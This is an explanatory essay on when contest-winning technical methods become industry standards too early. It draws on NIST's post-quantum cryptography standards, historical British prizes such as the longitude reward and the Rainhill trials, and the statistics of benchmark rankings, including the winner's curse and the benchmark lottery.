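# When a contest-winning method becomes the industry standard too early

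## What does it mean to standardize a contest winner too early?

Governments, companies and researchers often choose between rival technical methods by holding a contest, in which the organisers set a problem and decide how to judge the entries. Many winning methods have little effect outside the contest, but a few become the standard for a whole industry. The contest's conditions then affect people who never heard of it, because any weaknesses the organisers failed to test for go into use along with the winner.

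Encryption offers a recent example. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finished an eight-year search for encryption methods that could withstand a quantum computer. NIST (2024) standardized three of 82 candidates from 25 countries and urged system administrators to start installing them immediately. Two of the three are based on the same kind of mathematics, structured lattices. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported a new theoretical attack on some structured-lattice problems. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), found that the attack falls far short of breaking the standards, but still urged NIST to standardize more systems "based on diverse designs, even at some cost in efficiency". Three days later NIST (2026) said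 it remained confident in its standards and told organizations to adopt them faster.

NIST chose the winners through a contest, and they are now being built into many computer systems. Experts would now like a wider choice, though nobody has shown that NIST chose badly. Whether it chose too early depends on what "too early" means, which is harder to define than it seems.

### Prizes, benchmarks and shared tasks

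An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for whoever first or best meets a stated goal. The National Academies' workshop record, *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020), separates such prizes from awards for past achievement. Windham, in *A Taxonomy of Technology Prizes and Contests*, divides them further by how they end. In a goal-oriented contest, the sponsor names a feat and pays the first person to achieve it. In 1919, for example, a New York businessman offered $25,000 for a nonstop flight between New York and Paris, which Charles Lindbergh won in 1927. In a best-entry contest, the judges pay whoever did best in a set period, even if nobody did well. The Loebner Prize combined the two, with a small annual award for the most human-seeming computer program and $100,000 for the first whose answers nobody could tell from a person's.

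Sponsors can specify a contest's goal, test, scoring rule and deadline exactly. The CATS (Cheap Access to Space) Prize of 1998 offered $250,000 to the first private team to lift a two-kilogram payload at least 200 kilometres by November 8, 2000, without government money. The X PRIZE, worth $10 million, required a craft that could carry three people to make two suborbital flights within two weeks. The second flight was meant to ensure that the winning vehicle was reusable, so the sponsors had at least considered what it would be used for.

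According to the text on FindLaw, US law requires a federal agency running a prize competition to publish the subject, eligibility rules, registration process, prize amount and basis for selecting a winner. The list doesn't include what happens to the winning method afterwards.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare methods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components of a machine learning benchmark: a problem to solve, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Its simplest example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. A program must name the digit in each image, and its score is the share it gets right. Current methods reach about 99.87%, so researchers treat the problem as solved.

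A benchmark challenge is a contest run on such a test. *Towards impactful challenges* (Marot, Rousseau and Xu, 2023) describes competitions as lasting a couple of months and ending in a single ranking, while benchmarks often never end and allow several scores side by side. An open-ended test gives latecomers a chance, but it also gives everyone years to adjust their methods to the same questions.

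The third kind of contest is the shared task, in which research teams attempt the same problem on the same data and the organisers score them all the same way. Shared tasks developed in language technology. Parra Escartín, Reijers and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Considerations in NLP Shared Tasks*, date the first ones to 1987, in speech processing, and list four phases. Teams receive training data, then run their systems on a blind test set. The organisers compare the output with reference answers prepared beforehand, and the teams can then raise objections and validate the results. *Classification of Shared Tasks Used in Teaching* (2024) likens the procedure to a blinded experiment. The blind set is a hidden test, which entrants cannot see before scoring, so that they cannot prepare answers to known questions.

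These categories overlap in practice, and some contests fit none of them neatly. Alagic, Apon and colleagues (2022) call NIST's own procedure "competition-like" in *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*. The procedure had a goal, a deadline for entries and three published criteria (security, cost and performance, and algorithm and implementation characteristics). But NIST's staff weighed the candidates over several rounds, using public comments and their own analysis, rather than ranking them by a benchmark score.

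### Winning, becoming the default and becoming a standard

Winning a contest doesn't guarantee lasting use. Marot and colleagues complain that many AI challenges attract brief attention and leave nothing behind. Money doesn't always help either. In 1992 a group of 24 American utilities pooled $30 million for the manufacturer that could develop and sell a refrigerator using at least 25% less energy than regulations then allowed. They tied part of the prize to each unit sold, to give the winner a reason to promote the product. Whirlpool won and put the refrigerator on the market, but Windham recounts that energy prices then fell, few people wanted it, and the company dropped it.

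Some winning methods spread, and they can first become defaults, which most practitioners use unless they have a reason not to, whether or not a rule requires it. A data format from the CoNLL shared tasks, an annual series on language processing, became a default among people who write software to analyse sentences. Two techniques for training neural networks, dropout and batch normalization, also became defaults. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that researchers adopted them because they raised scores on ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

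A formal standard is a method or requirement that a recognised body publishes and that laws or contracts often make mandatory. The international electrotechnical vocabulary, in Electropedia's entry *standard* (2013), defines the underlying document as one "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". A note adds that standards should draw on the "consolidated results of science, technology and experience". A contest can supply results from science and technology, but the winning method usually has little experience behind it when it wins.

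A formal standard can be harder to abandon than a default. Practitioners can stop using a default individually, without permission, but the body that publishes a formal standard may have to revise it first. Until then, a supplier whose contract names the old method may have to keep providing it, even if its engineers prefer another.

People may all use a method because it is the best one, so wide use is not evidence of a problem. Lock-in is a state in which users keep a method because switching would take too much time or money, even if a better one exists. The two can look identical from outside. One way to tell them apart is to ask what users would do if switching took no time or money. If they would stay, the method is popular on its merits. That experiment can hardly ever be run. The obvious substitute is to watch what newcomers choose, since they have nothing to switch from, but they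 may still pick the popular method because its popularity brings more tools and more colleagues who know it. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption.

Better evidence exists for ImageNet. Researchers built a new test set by following the original procedure and ran the well-known models on it. The models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka find that absolute scores also fall sharply on quite different collections of images, while rankings mostly hold. So the methods that won on ImageNet were better at classifying images than the ones they beat. Their popularity looks largely deserved for that job, at least, even though the winning scores overestimated their accuracy.

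### A working test for "too early"

Premature lock-in is lock-in that occurs before a method has gone through testing under the conditions in which people will use it. To apply that definition to real cases it helps to break it into three parts, all of which must hold:

1. Nobody had tried the method under its conditions of use when it became the default or the standard.
2. The alternatives lost support.
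3. Switching to another method became costly.

The first part makes the lock-in premature. Conditions of use include the data, equipment and people a method has to work with, and for a security method, the attackers. A contest tests these only partly. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a good benchmark score supports a prediction about new cases from the same source if the method is independent of the test data, the test cases are a random sample of that source, and there are enough of them. Cases in real use seldom come from the same source, so robustness and generality matter too. Robustness is how well the method keeps working when conditions change or someone tries to make it fail, and generality is how well it works on problems unlike those in its test.

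A method can be general without being very robust. The ImageNet winners kept their lead on other image collections, which is some evidence of generality, but small corruptions of an image sharply reduced their performance.

Repeating the contest does not show whether the winner is ready to become a standard. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, points out that a benchmark can give consistent scores while leaving out much of what it is supposed to cover. Competition can widen this gap because teams tune their systems to the metric that decides who wins. Parra Escartín and colleagues warn that the winning systems may not be the best ones to use in practice. Prizes for spectacular feats have the same weakness. Lindbergh's flight was a great achievement, but it did not show that anyone could make money carrying passengers or mail across the Atlantic.

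No method is ever tried under every condition, so this part of the test can fairly require trials only under the conditions that informed people could have named at the time.

The loss of alternatives is easier to observe. Funders stop paying for the runners-up, researchers move to other topics, and nobody maintains the software. At the National Academies workshop, Zorina Khan of Bowdoin College, a sceptic about prizes, argued that systems in which a panel hands out the rewards tend to have no process for correcting errors. In a market, customers can leave a poor product for a rival, but if a panel has picked the wrong method and the rivals have gone, users have nothing to switch to. Khan's criticism is strong against contests that pick a single winner and stop supporting everyone else. It is weaker where the organisers keep other entrants going, as NIST did by standardizing one signature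 method based on different mathematics as a backup and continuing to evaluate others.

The last part is switching costs, which include new equipment, retraining, rewritten contracts and the risk of breaking something during the change. The opposite is replaceability (cryptographers call it agility), meaning how cheaply and quickly users can switch methods. If a method takes years to install, removing it will probably take years too.

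The definition requires all three conditions because a case that lacks any of them is milder. An untried method that users can easily drop is an experiment, and people gain experience through experiments. A method that everyone depends on after long trials in real use is an ordinary standard, even if it would be hard to replace. Whirlpool's refrigerator locked nobody in, since shoppers could and did buy other refrigerators.

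The test doesn't specify how much support the alternatives must lose or how costly changing over must be, so two careful people could disagree about the same case. But each part concerns facts available at the time or soon after, such as the conditions of the trial, the funding of the alternatives and the cost of changing over, so people can apply the test without waiting for a disaster.

### Why a later failure proves little by itself

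A method's later failure doesn't prove that its sponsors standardized it too early, because that also depends on what else they could have done. In the encryption case, CIRG recommended continuing the move to the new standards despite the new attack, because delay would prolong the use of older systems that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than the attack requires. Even if somebody breaks a lattice standard in ten years' time, adopting it in 2024 could still have been the right decision if the realistic alternative was to keep using something weaker.

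To call a choice "too early" is therefore to claim that a better option existed, judged by what people knew then, or that waiting would have produced one or at least revealed the trouble. A hidden flaw is a serious weakness that exists when a method is selected but that people find only later. Another year of ordinary trials would have exposed some hidden flaws, so a delay would have helped. Others remain undetected until someone invents a new technique, and the sponsors could have waited a long time without finding them.

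It is just as easy to overlook a premature choice because the method turned out to be sound. A sponsor that imposes a barely tested method on everyone has still standardized it too early. Counting the contest winners that later failed would therefore be a poor measure of how often premature lock-in happens. The count would include reasonable decisions that turned out badly, and it would miss reckless decisions that happened to work and flaws that nobody has found yet.

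### From test to replacement

A contest winner can pass through five stages: test, winner, default, requirement and replacement. In the test, the organisers decide which qualities count. They then narrow many entries to one or a few winners. A winner becomes the default when practitioners stop comparing it with other methods, and a requirement when a standards body, law or contract mandates it. People replace it when something better appears or the old method breaks.

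Few methods reach the final stage, and they don't all follow the same path. The refrigerator stopped at the second stage. Dropout became a default without any rule requiring it. NIST's encryption methods went almost straight from winning to formal standards before they were widely used, so much of the experience with them will come after the decision. For that situation, CIRG advised combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and building systems so that engineers can quickly replace one scheme with another.

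## Did historic prize winners become standard practice?

The contests of the 18th and 19th centuries are old enough for historians to trace the winners until they were replaced. Three British cases ended differently. After the Longitude Act of 1714, the winning idea spread, but in machines quite different from the one that won. The winner of the Rainhill locomotive trials of 1829 became the model for later engines. In the railway gauge trials of 1845 and 1846, the faster system lost to a rival that already had far more track.

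### The longitude rewards

Longitude is how far east or west a place is. The earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a navigator who knows both the local time and the time at a fixed place such as Greenwich can convert the difference into degrees. Navigators could get the local time from the sun, but Greenwich time was harder to find because no clock of the early 18th century ran steadily on a rolling ship.

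Parliament offered £20,000 for a method that found longitude to within half a degree. It offered smaller sums for accuracy to within 40 minutes of arc or one degree, according to History of Information's *The British Government Provides Financial Incentive for Finding the Longitude at Sea*. Half a degree corresponds to two minutes of clock time, so a clock could gain or lose only about three seconds a day on a six-week crossing to the West Indies. The Act allowed any type of method, but the method had to be tried on such a crossing and be "practicable and useful at sea". The Act did not define "useful".

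John Harrison, a carpenter and self-taught clockmaker, worked on the problem for more than three decades. He built three large sea clocks and then a timekeeper, now called H4, that looked like an oversized pocket watch. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*, H4 sailed to Jamaica in 1761, but the Board of Longitude, the commissioners who judged the entries, decided that the test was insufficient. After a second voyage, to Barbados in 1764, the Board confirmed that H4 had kept time within the strictest limit in the Act.

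The Board still didn't pay in full. It recommended paying £10,000 once Harrison had explained how the watch worked, and the rest, less what he had already received, once other makers had shown they could make similar watches. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Proposal by the Board of Longitude to pay John Harrison* records that the copies would have to pass their own trial, to the same accuracy of half a degree. Parliament wrote the recommendations into law in May 1765.

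Harrison thought, with some justification, that the Board had changed the rules after he had won. He explained the watch under oath that August but resisted making copies. According to Cambridge Digital Library's *National Maritime Museum Manuscripts*, he was old, he thought more watches unnecessary, and copying H4 was particularly hard because the Board was keeping it from him. Sources differ on who was supposed to make the copies. The Naval Historical Society of Australia says the Board asked Harrison himself for two more timekeepers.

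However badly the Board treated Harrison, it had a sensible reason for wanting copies. One watch from one exceptional craftsman proved that a clock could find longitude, but a navy needed hundreds of them, and nobody knew whether anyone else could make one. (Some modern contests make reproduction by a second team a condition of winning.)

The Board also had H4 tested on land, at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich, where it did poorly over ten months. Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, reported that it had gained almost 20 seconds a day from the start. A navigator can subtract a steady gain, but H4 had kept nearly correct time on the way to Barbados, before Harrison took it apart to show the experts. Maskelyne concluded that nobody could dismantle and reassemble the watch without considerably changing its rate. Harrison disputed the report in *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by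 the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne*. If Maskelyne was right, the fault would have mattered in service, where watches need cleaning and repair, and a single voyage could not have exposed it.

Larcum Kendall, a London watchmaker who had been one of the experts, then made a close copy for the Board. It worked well enough for James Cook to rely on it in the Pacific. But Kendall charged £450 and received another £50, according to Quill & Pad (2024), a watch magazine, and few shipowners would pay that. The Board next asked him for a simpler and much cheaper version, which he finished in about 1771 (Royal Museums Greenwich, *K2*).

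Two other London makers, John Arnold and Thomas Earnshaw, designed the chronometers that ships eventually carried. They mainly improved the escapement, the part that releases the clockwork one step at a time and pushes the balance wheel to keep it swinging. In their spring detent version, the balance swings free for most of each beat, so friction disturbs it less. Earnshaw's chronometers were also easier to make. *512*, a catalogue entry from Royal Museums Greenwich, notes that his design differs little from marine chronometers of the mid-20th century. *Arnold & Earnshaw*, a history for watch collectors, reports that Captain William Bligh bought an Earnshaw chronometer in 1791 for 40 guineas, less than a tenth of the price of Kendall's copy.

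Later makers kept very little of Harrison's mechanism. Gould, in *The Marine Chronometer* (1923), found only one of Harrison's inventions that they had not superseded, a device that keeps the clock running while somebody winds it. Harrison's main legacy was the knowledge that a portable clock could be used to find longitude at sea.

The chronometer took decades to become standard, according to figures collected in *Solving the longitude puzzle* (Miotto and Pascali, 2025). In 1780, sixteen years after the Barbados voyage, no East India Company ship had one. Between 1790 and 1792, chronometer readings rose from a minority of the longitude entries in the company's logs to more than 82%. Around 1800, the Royal Navy was supplying one chronometer to most ships going abroad, although a crew needed three to identify a faulty one. Other European merchant ships followed in the 1830s, and adoption was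 not complete until the 1840s.

During those decades navigators could also measure the moon's distance from certain stars and look up the corresponding Greenwich time in printed tables. This lunar method was cheap, but it needed a clear sky and, at first, about four hours of calculation. The Board paid for the tables as well as for clocks. Schaffer (2014), in *Chronometers, charts, charisma*, says that sailors often combined the two methods, and that Cook's navigators used the moon to reset the watch. He adds that Parliament had set up a range of rewards, often to cover inventors' costs, rather than a single prize. Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022) goes further and likens the Board to a modern research funder, since it supported Harrison for three decades and then paid others to make his invention affordable.

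The longitude case meets none of the criteria for premature lock-in. The winning watch never became the default, its main rival kept its funding, and a captain could adopt a better chronometer by buying one. Patents may also have helped prevent lock-in. Burton and Nicholas (2017), in *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, found that chronometer inventors often patented their work, which the Act allowed, and argue that patents encouraged them to disclose their designs.

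### The Rainhill trials

In 1829 the Liverpool and Manchester Railway was nearly finished, but its directors had not decided what would pull the trains. Two consulting engineers, James Walker and John Rastrick, had recommended fixed steam engines beside the track to haul the carriages with ropes. Others on the project, especially its engineer, George Stephenson, wanted locomotives. The directors offered £500 for the best locomotive and made Rastrick one of the three judges.

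The entry conditions resembled a purchase order. An engine had to consume its own smoke, weigh no more than six tons, and cost the company no more than £550. It needed two safety valves and a boiler pressure of no more than 50 pounds per square inch. A six-ton engine had to pull 20 tons at ten miles an hour on level track, "day by day".

The judges then turned these conditions into a test. Each engine had to pull three times its own weight back and forth along a level stretch of the company's line at Rainhill. It had to make ten round trips, a total of 35 miles, which was about the distance from Liverpool to Manchester. After taking on fuel and water, the engine had to make ten more to represent the return journey, and average at least ten miles an hour.

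Five machines turned up. A horse walking on a moving belt powered *Cycloped*, which was never a serious contender. *Perseverance* was damaged on the way to the trials and could not reach the required speed. *Novelty*, the crowd's favourite, was very fast, but its pipes and boiler joints kept failing. Timothy Hackworth's *Sans Pareil* was over the weight limit for a four-wheeled engine. The judges let it run, but it broke down during the first set of trips. *Rocket*, by Stephenson, his son Robert and the railway's treasurer Henry Booth, was the only one to finish. It comfortably beat the required average speed and at its fastest reached nearly 30 miles an hour.

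*Rocket* won largely because of how it made steam. Its boiler carried hot gas from the fire through the water in 25 narrow copper tubes, while most earlier boilers used one or two wide flues. The tubes gave the gas much more surface to heat the water. Used steam escaped up the chimney through a narrowed pipe and drew air through the fire, so the fire burned hotter when the engine worked harder. The pistons drove the wheels directly, without the beams and levers of older engines.

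The company soon ordered more engines from the Stephensons and no longer considered fixed engines for the main line. *Rocket* was out of date within about a year. Its steeply sloping cylinders made it sway at speed, so the Stephensons lowered the cylinders on the next engines and placed them almost level under the front of the boiler in *Planet*, of 1830. But builders kept the many-tubed boiler, the separate firebox and the steam-driven draught until the end of steam in the 20th century.

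Rainhill is the strongest of the three cases in favor of contests. The course was part of the real railway, the distance matched the real journey, and the price limit ruled out the high cost that held back Harrison's watch. The main gap was that running well for one day didn't prove an engine could do so "day by day". An engine that broke down on the day could also still be useful, as *Sans Pareil* was for years on the Bolton and Leigh Railway. Buying engines a few at a time protected the company, because it could change the next order when *Rocket* turned out to sway.

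### The gauge trials

A railway's gauge is the distance between its rails. Stephenson took his gauge, which settled at 4 feet 8½ inches, from the colliery lines of north-east England. Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it too narrow for fast trains and built the Great Western Railway to a gauge of just over seven feet. From 1844 the two systems met at Gloucester, where passengers had to change trains and porters had to move freight between wagons by hand.

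Parliament responded in 1845 with a royal commission made up of an army engineer, a mathematician and the Astronomer Royal. Brunel proposed a trial, and the companies ran it that winter. The Great Western ran its locomotive *Ixion* between London and Didcot, while the narrow-gauge side ran its engines between York and Darlington. *Ixion* reached about 60 miles an hour with 80 tons. The best narrow-gauge run reached about 53 with 50 tons, and another narrow-gauge engine derailed and overturned.

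The two sides used different engines on different lines, so the runs compared whole railways and could not isolate the effect of the gauge. The commissioners still accepted that the broad gauge was better for fast passenger trains, but they recommended the narrow gauge because Britain had about 1,900 miles of it and fewer than 300 miles of broad gauge. Converting the broad lines would also be cheaper, since broad-gauge trains would not fit through the tunnels on the narrow lines. And the commissioners thought the narrow gauge suited ordinary goods traffic better.

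The Gauge Act of 1846 required new passenger lines in Great Britain to use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, with exceptions that let the Great Western keep using broad gauge in its own territory. The company converted its last broad-gauge track in 1892.

This was lock-in, but it is hard to call it premature. The narrow gauge had carried trains for decades, so people knew how it behaved in use. The commissioners were also choosing for a country that already had lines in both gauges. Mixing gauges caused problems that everyone could see at Gloucester but that a speed trial could not measure. The advantage of having an installed base, the economists' term for what is already in place, outweighed the difference in performance.

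The cases ended so differently partly because users depended on one another to different degrees. A captain could buy an Earnshaw chronometer whatever other ships carried, and a railway could order a better engine without asking its neighbours. But a railway that changed its gauge alone would have cut itself off from neighbouring lines.

### What larger samples show

Three famous cases cannot show how often winners become standard practice, and writers on prizes tend to reuse the same few. Zorina Khan, the critic of prize panels, calls the longitude reward and several other favourites "potentially misleading case studies" in *Inventing Prizes* (2015). For example, Khan searched the patent records and found that Louis Daguerre never had a French patent. He had lobbied for a pension, but economists have cited the French government's supposed purchase of his photography patent in 1839 as a model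 for buying inventions for the public.

As in the longitude story, the methods rewarded in photography and food preservation gave way to other versions of the same general ideas. Daguerre's process spread quickly, but photographers later dropped it for William Fox Talbot's, which made prints from negatives. Nicolas Appert received 10,000 francs in 1810 for preserving food in heated glass bottles. The bottles were poorly suited to an army on the march, and the English method of canning proved more efficient.

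Khan writes that Harrison waited 47 years for compensation and that it came from a source other than the Board. She can only mean the final settlement, because the Board agreed to pay him £500 as early as 1737.

The two leading prize-giving societies of the period did not reliably find important inventions. By 1820 the French Society for the Encouragement of National Industry had granted only 41.6% of the prize money it had offered. London's Society of Arts refused to reward patented inventions, so people with valuable ideas patented them, and the society mostly received the rest. Up to 1782, during the early Industrial Revolution, 7.3% of the London society's payments went to manufacturing. Works in Progress describes the no-patent rule more favorably, as a way to save money for things that patents neglected, such as lifeboats and a device that replaced children in cleaning chimneys. Both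 explanations could be true, and under either one the society's winners are a poor sample of the technologies that industry went on to use.

Khan also assembled much larger samples. One, drawn from biographical dictionaries (Khan 2011, *Premium Inventions*), covers 435 notable British inventors, each credited with at least one invention between 1790 and 1930. Fewer than 40% of them ever received a prize. An elite education doubled an inventor's chance of getting one, while scientific or technical training made no significant difference. In a parallel American sample, prizes seemed to depend more on the technology than on who had invented it.

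Khan also studied about 20,000 entries to industrial fairs in 19th-century American cities, matching them to patents and census records. Wealthier exhibitors were more likely to win gold and silver medals, but almost all of the variation in who won remained unexplained. When offered a choice between a medal and its value in cash, manufacturers typically chose the medal because they could print it on their packaging. So a prize could help sell a product even when it carried little information about quality, which is one way a contest can spread the wrong method.

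These fairs were very different from Rainhill, though. Their juries gave medals for neatness, cheapness, good looks and even an exhibitor's triumph over hardship. Khan's results are strong evidence against contests that a panel judges by loose criteria, but much weaker evidence against contests that measure performance.

Engineers from the Royal Agricultural Society of England tried reaping machines on working farms at harvest time and built an instrument to record how hard a team had to pull each plough. The judges could withhold a prize if no entry was good enough. In 1877 they withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine, then awarded it to Cyrus McCormick's improved version a year later.

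In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011) studied the society's competitions from 1839 to 1939, which had 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards. Prizes drew competitors. Each additional medal on offer was associated with about 12% more entries, and doubling the prize money with about 7% more. Money was not the main attraction, since the typical cash award was about a third of the price of one machine. This society, at least, was seeing the technology that mattered, since the entries included almost two-thirds of the inventions on a standard list of important advances in farm machinery.

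Whether the prizes produced more invention is harder to establish. A society may offer prizes in fields that are already advancing quickly, and the prizes then get credit for progress that would have happened anyway. From 1856 to 1872, however, the society rotated its prizes through three groups of machinery on a fixed schedule, regardless of what inventors were doing. In those years, each extra medal was associated with about 8% more patents in its field, and about 18% more patents whose owners later paid £50 to keep them in force. The second estimate weakens when the calculation includes prize money. Over the whole century, the effect on patent numbers was too small to distinguish from chance.

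Prizes might also just move inventors from one field to another. The 2011 working paper concluded that this movement could not explain the increase, but the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), allows that it explains part of the increase.

Khan is much more sceptical about prizes than Brunt and colleagues, but because they study different questions, their results conflict less than their conclusions do. Khan mostly studies who wins and finds that juries often rewarded the wrong things. Brunt and colleagues study whether inventors respond to a prize and find that they do when the test is serious.

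Neither study tracks how widely the winning inventions were used. Khan finds that patents had effects on other inventions nearby, but finds no such effects for prizes. Brunt and colleagues' closest measure of use is whether a patent's owner paid the £50 renewal fee, due by the end of the third year. An owner who paid it presumably expected the patent to earn something, but farmers may still have bought very few of the machines. Neither study records a winner's market share, what became of the losing designs, what it cost to switch, or which faults appeared later.

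The agricultural records contain one hint about lock-in. The society held a show almost every year, so last year's winner soon faced new rivals, and established manufacturers resented this. One complained in 1856 that somebody would always be trying to find an improvement and "there is no knowing where will be the end to it". This suggests that repeated contests kept the market open, but it is only one manufacturer's complaint. To find out how often farmers became locked into a prize-winning plough or reaper, somebody would have to trace sales of both winners and losers for decades after each show.

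## What does a contest measure?

A contest measures how well each entry does on the organisers' test, which stands in for a broader need. At Rainhill, one day of running stood in for daily service. Modern contests usually turn the need into a score in several steps. Each step leaves out part of the need and can change who wins.

### From a need to a score

Suppose hospitals want software that helps doctors treat tumours. A contest can't easily score that, so the organisers choose a narrower task, such as outlining the tumour in a scan, which researchers call segmentation. The task doesn't test whether doctors would trust the outline or treat patients differently because of it.

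The organisers then need scans, and they use the ones they can get. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 249 contests held between 2018 and 2023, which comprised 458 tasks. About 70% of the tasks used data from the United States, and 1% used data from Africa. The median task drew on one medical centre and two scanning devices, so a program could win many of these contests without being tested on scans from a second hospital. MRI scans appeared more than four times as often as their share of American medical imaging would suggest, and ultrasound about a sixth as often.

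People also have to supply a contest's correct answers, and experts can disagree about where a tumour ends. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of the photographs in ImageNet have more than one plausible label, although the benchmark gives each only one.

A contest also needs a metric, the rule for scoring each answer. The ImageNet contest allowed five guesses per picture and accepted the answer if any guess matched the label. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a program that guessed miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan would get full marks, while one that guessed two other kinds of schnauzer and some objects likely to be on a street would get nothing.

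The organisers then combine the results from many cases, usually by averaging. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes how the mean and the median rank game-playing programs differently on a set of 46 Atari games that researchers use to compare them. In a few games the programs score orders of magnitude higher than people, so those games dominate the mean. Many researchers prefer the median for that reason, but it barely reflects how badly a program does in its worst games.

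The last step is to fix the test conditions. Contests for AI agents usually run a language model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 benchmarks for such agents. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that comes from lasting differences between the things being compared. It was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the models themselves. A leaderboard can therefore be an excellent guide for a buyer who will use exactly the combination listed, even if it is a poor guide to which model is better.

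A longer test would not solve this. Hardy and colleagues calculate that where the main problem is that researchers have tried so few scaffolds, even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. The wording of a question can also matter. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) reports that the success of seven small open models on a single question varied by 10 to 50 percentage points across natural rewordings. The current leading models are far stronger and may vary less.

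### The winner's curse

Even a well-designed test gives noisy scores, because it contains only a sample of the cases that matter. The entry with the best score is usually good, but it is also likely to have been lucky. This effect is called the winner's curse, and its best-known examples come from auctions, where the bidders who overestimate an item's value tend to win. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reports that in a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases, the winning bids added up to $900 million and the second-highest bids to only $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01.

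To see how large the effect is in a contest, suppose that n entries are equally good. Each score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The best score stays below a given level only if every score does. Let Φ(x) be the probability that one entry's noise, measured in units of σ, is below x. The probability that all n are below x is then Φ(x)ⁿ. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the largest, nΦ(x)ⁿ⁻¹φ(x), where φ is the normal bell curve. The average amount by which the best score exceeds the true quality is therefore

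σ × n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx, taken over all values of x.

*Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives a general version of this integral, which a computer can evaluate. The result is zero for a single entry, 0.85σ for three, 1.54σ for ten and 2.51σ for a hundred. If σ is one point, the top scorer among a hundred equally good entries will on average score two and a half points above its true score. A larger contest inflates the winner's score more, but the effect grows slowly, since going from ten entries to a hundred adds only about one σ.

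Real entries differ in quality, so a high score is partly deserved. Suppose true quality is also normally distributed, with variance τ² around the mean. The scores then have variance τ² + σ², and quality accounts for a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of it. The best estimate of an entry's quality keeps that share of its lead over the mean:

expected quality = mean + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (score − mean).

With a mean of 80, σ = τ = 1 and a top score of 84, the share is one half, so the winner's expected quality is 82. A top score of 84 would not be unusual, because the scores have a standard deviation of √2 and the top score among a hundred such entries would average about 83.5.

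The formula needs no further correction for the entry having won. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) describes 10,000 simulated experiments in which only results above a threshold counted as successes. The raw estimates for the successes were too high, but the adjusted ones were right on average. However, the simulation used the correct mean and spread, which the organisers of a real contest have to estimate from the entries.

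If every score is equally noisy, the adjustment doesn't change the order. The winner is still the entry most likely to be best, though that probability may not be high. If the runner-up scored 83.5, its expected quality is 81.75, and the winner has only about a 60% chance of actually being better. The order can change when some scores are noisier than others. An entry that the judges tested on fewer cases might score 84.5 with a σ of 2. The adjustment keeps only a fifth of its lead over the average, which lowers its expected quality to 80.9, well below the more precisely measured entry's 82. Ranking by raw score therefore favours entries that the judges measured less precisely.

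In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the winner's curse inflates the top score on 14 language-model benchmarks. They repeatedly drew random samples of each benchmark's tasks and ranked the models again on each sample. They then measured how far each sample's winner exceeded its own score on the full benchmark, and rescaled the excess to the full number of tasks. The estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, with the largest figure coming from a benchmark with only 50 tasks.

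One of the 14 was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. In a February 2026 snapshot, two of its 173 entries shared first place with 79.2%, which Xu and colleagues adjust to 78.3%. If all 173 had been equally good and their luck independent, the formula for identical entries would give an inflation of nearly five points. The real inflation is presumably smaller because most entries were too weak to win by luck, and because models tend to fail on the same hard problems.

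The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation, which is itself less than a point. Xu and colleagues place 13 entries in a leading group whose order could not be determined from the test. Halving the inflation would take about four times as many tasks. Their correction accounts only for luck in which tasks were sampled, so it would not remove inflation caused by a developer tuning a model to the benchmark.

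### The benchmark lottery

Using more tasks of the same kind reduces luck, but someone still has to choose which kinds to include. The ranking can depend on that choice, which Dehghani and colleagues call a "benchmark lottery". They took the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a benchmark that averages eight language tasks, and calculated how the models would have ranked on other combinations of the same tasks. The 70 possible combinations of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different top threes.

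In other fields, too, rankings depended on which tasks were included. Long Range Arena compares eleven models on long inputs, and its overall winner came first on none of the five tasks that Dehghani and colleagues list separately. Removing one task, which involves working through nested lists of operations, put another model on top. On a benchmark of 19 image tasks, the ranking from a single task had an average correlation of about 0.60 with the overall ranking (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), and for some tasks the correlation was negative.

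A winner that leads on no single task is not necessarily a mistake, because users may want an all-rounder. The SuperGLUE result is also easy to exaggerate. Averages over four tasks are noisier than averages over eight, so the choice of tasks may not explain every change of winner. And if six models won, about 49 never did, so choosing different tasks changed which strong model came first but did not make weak models win.

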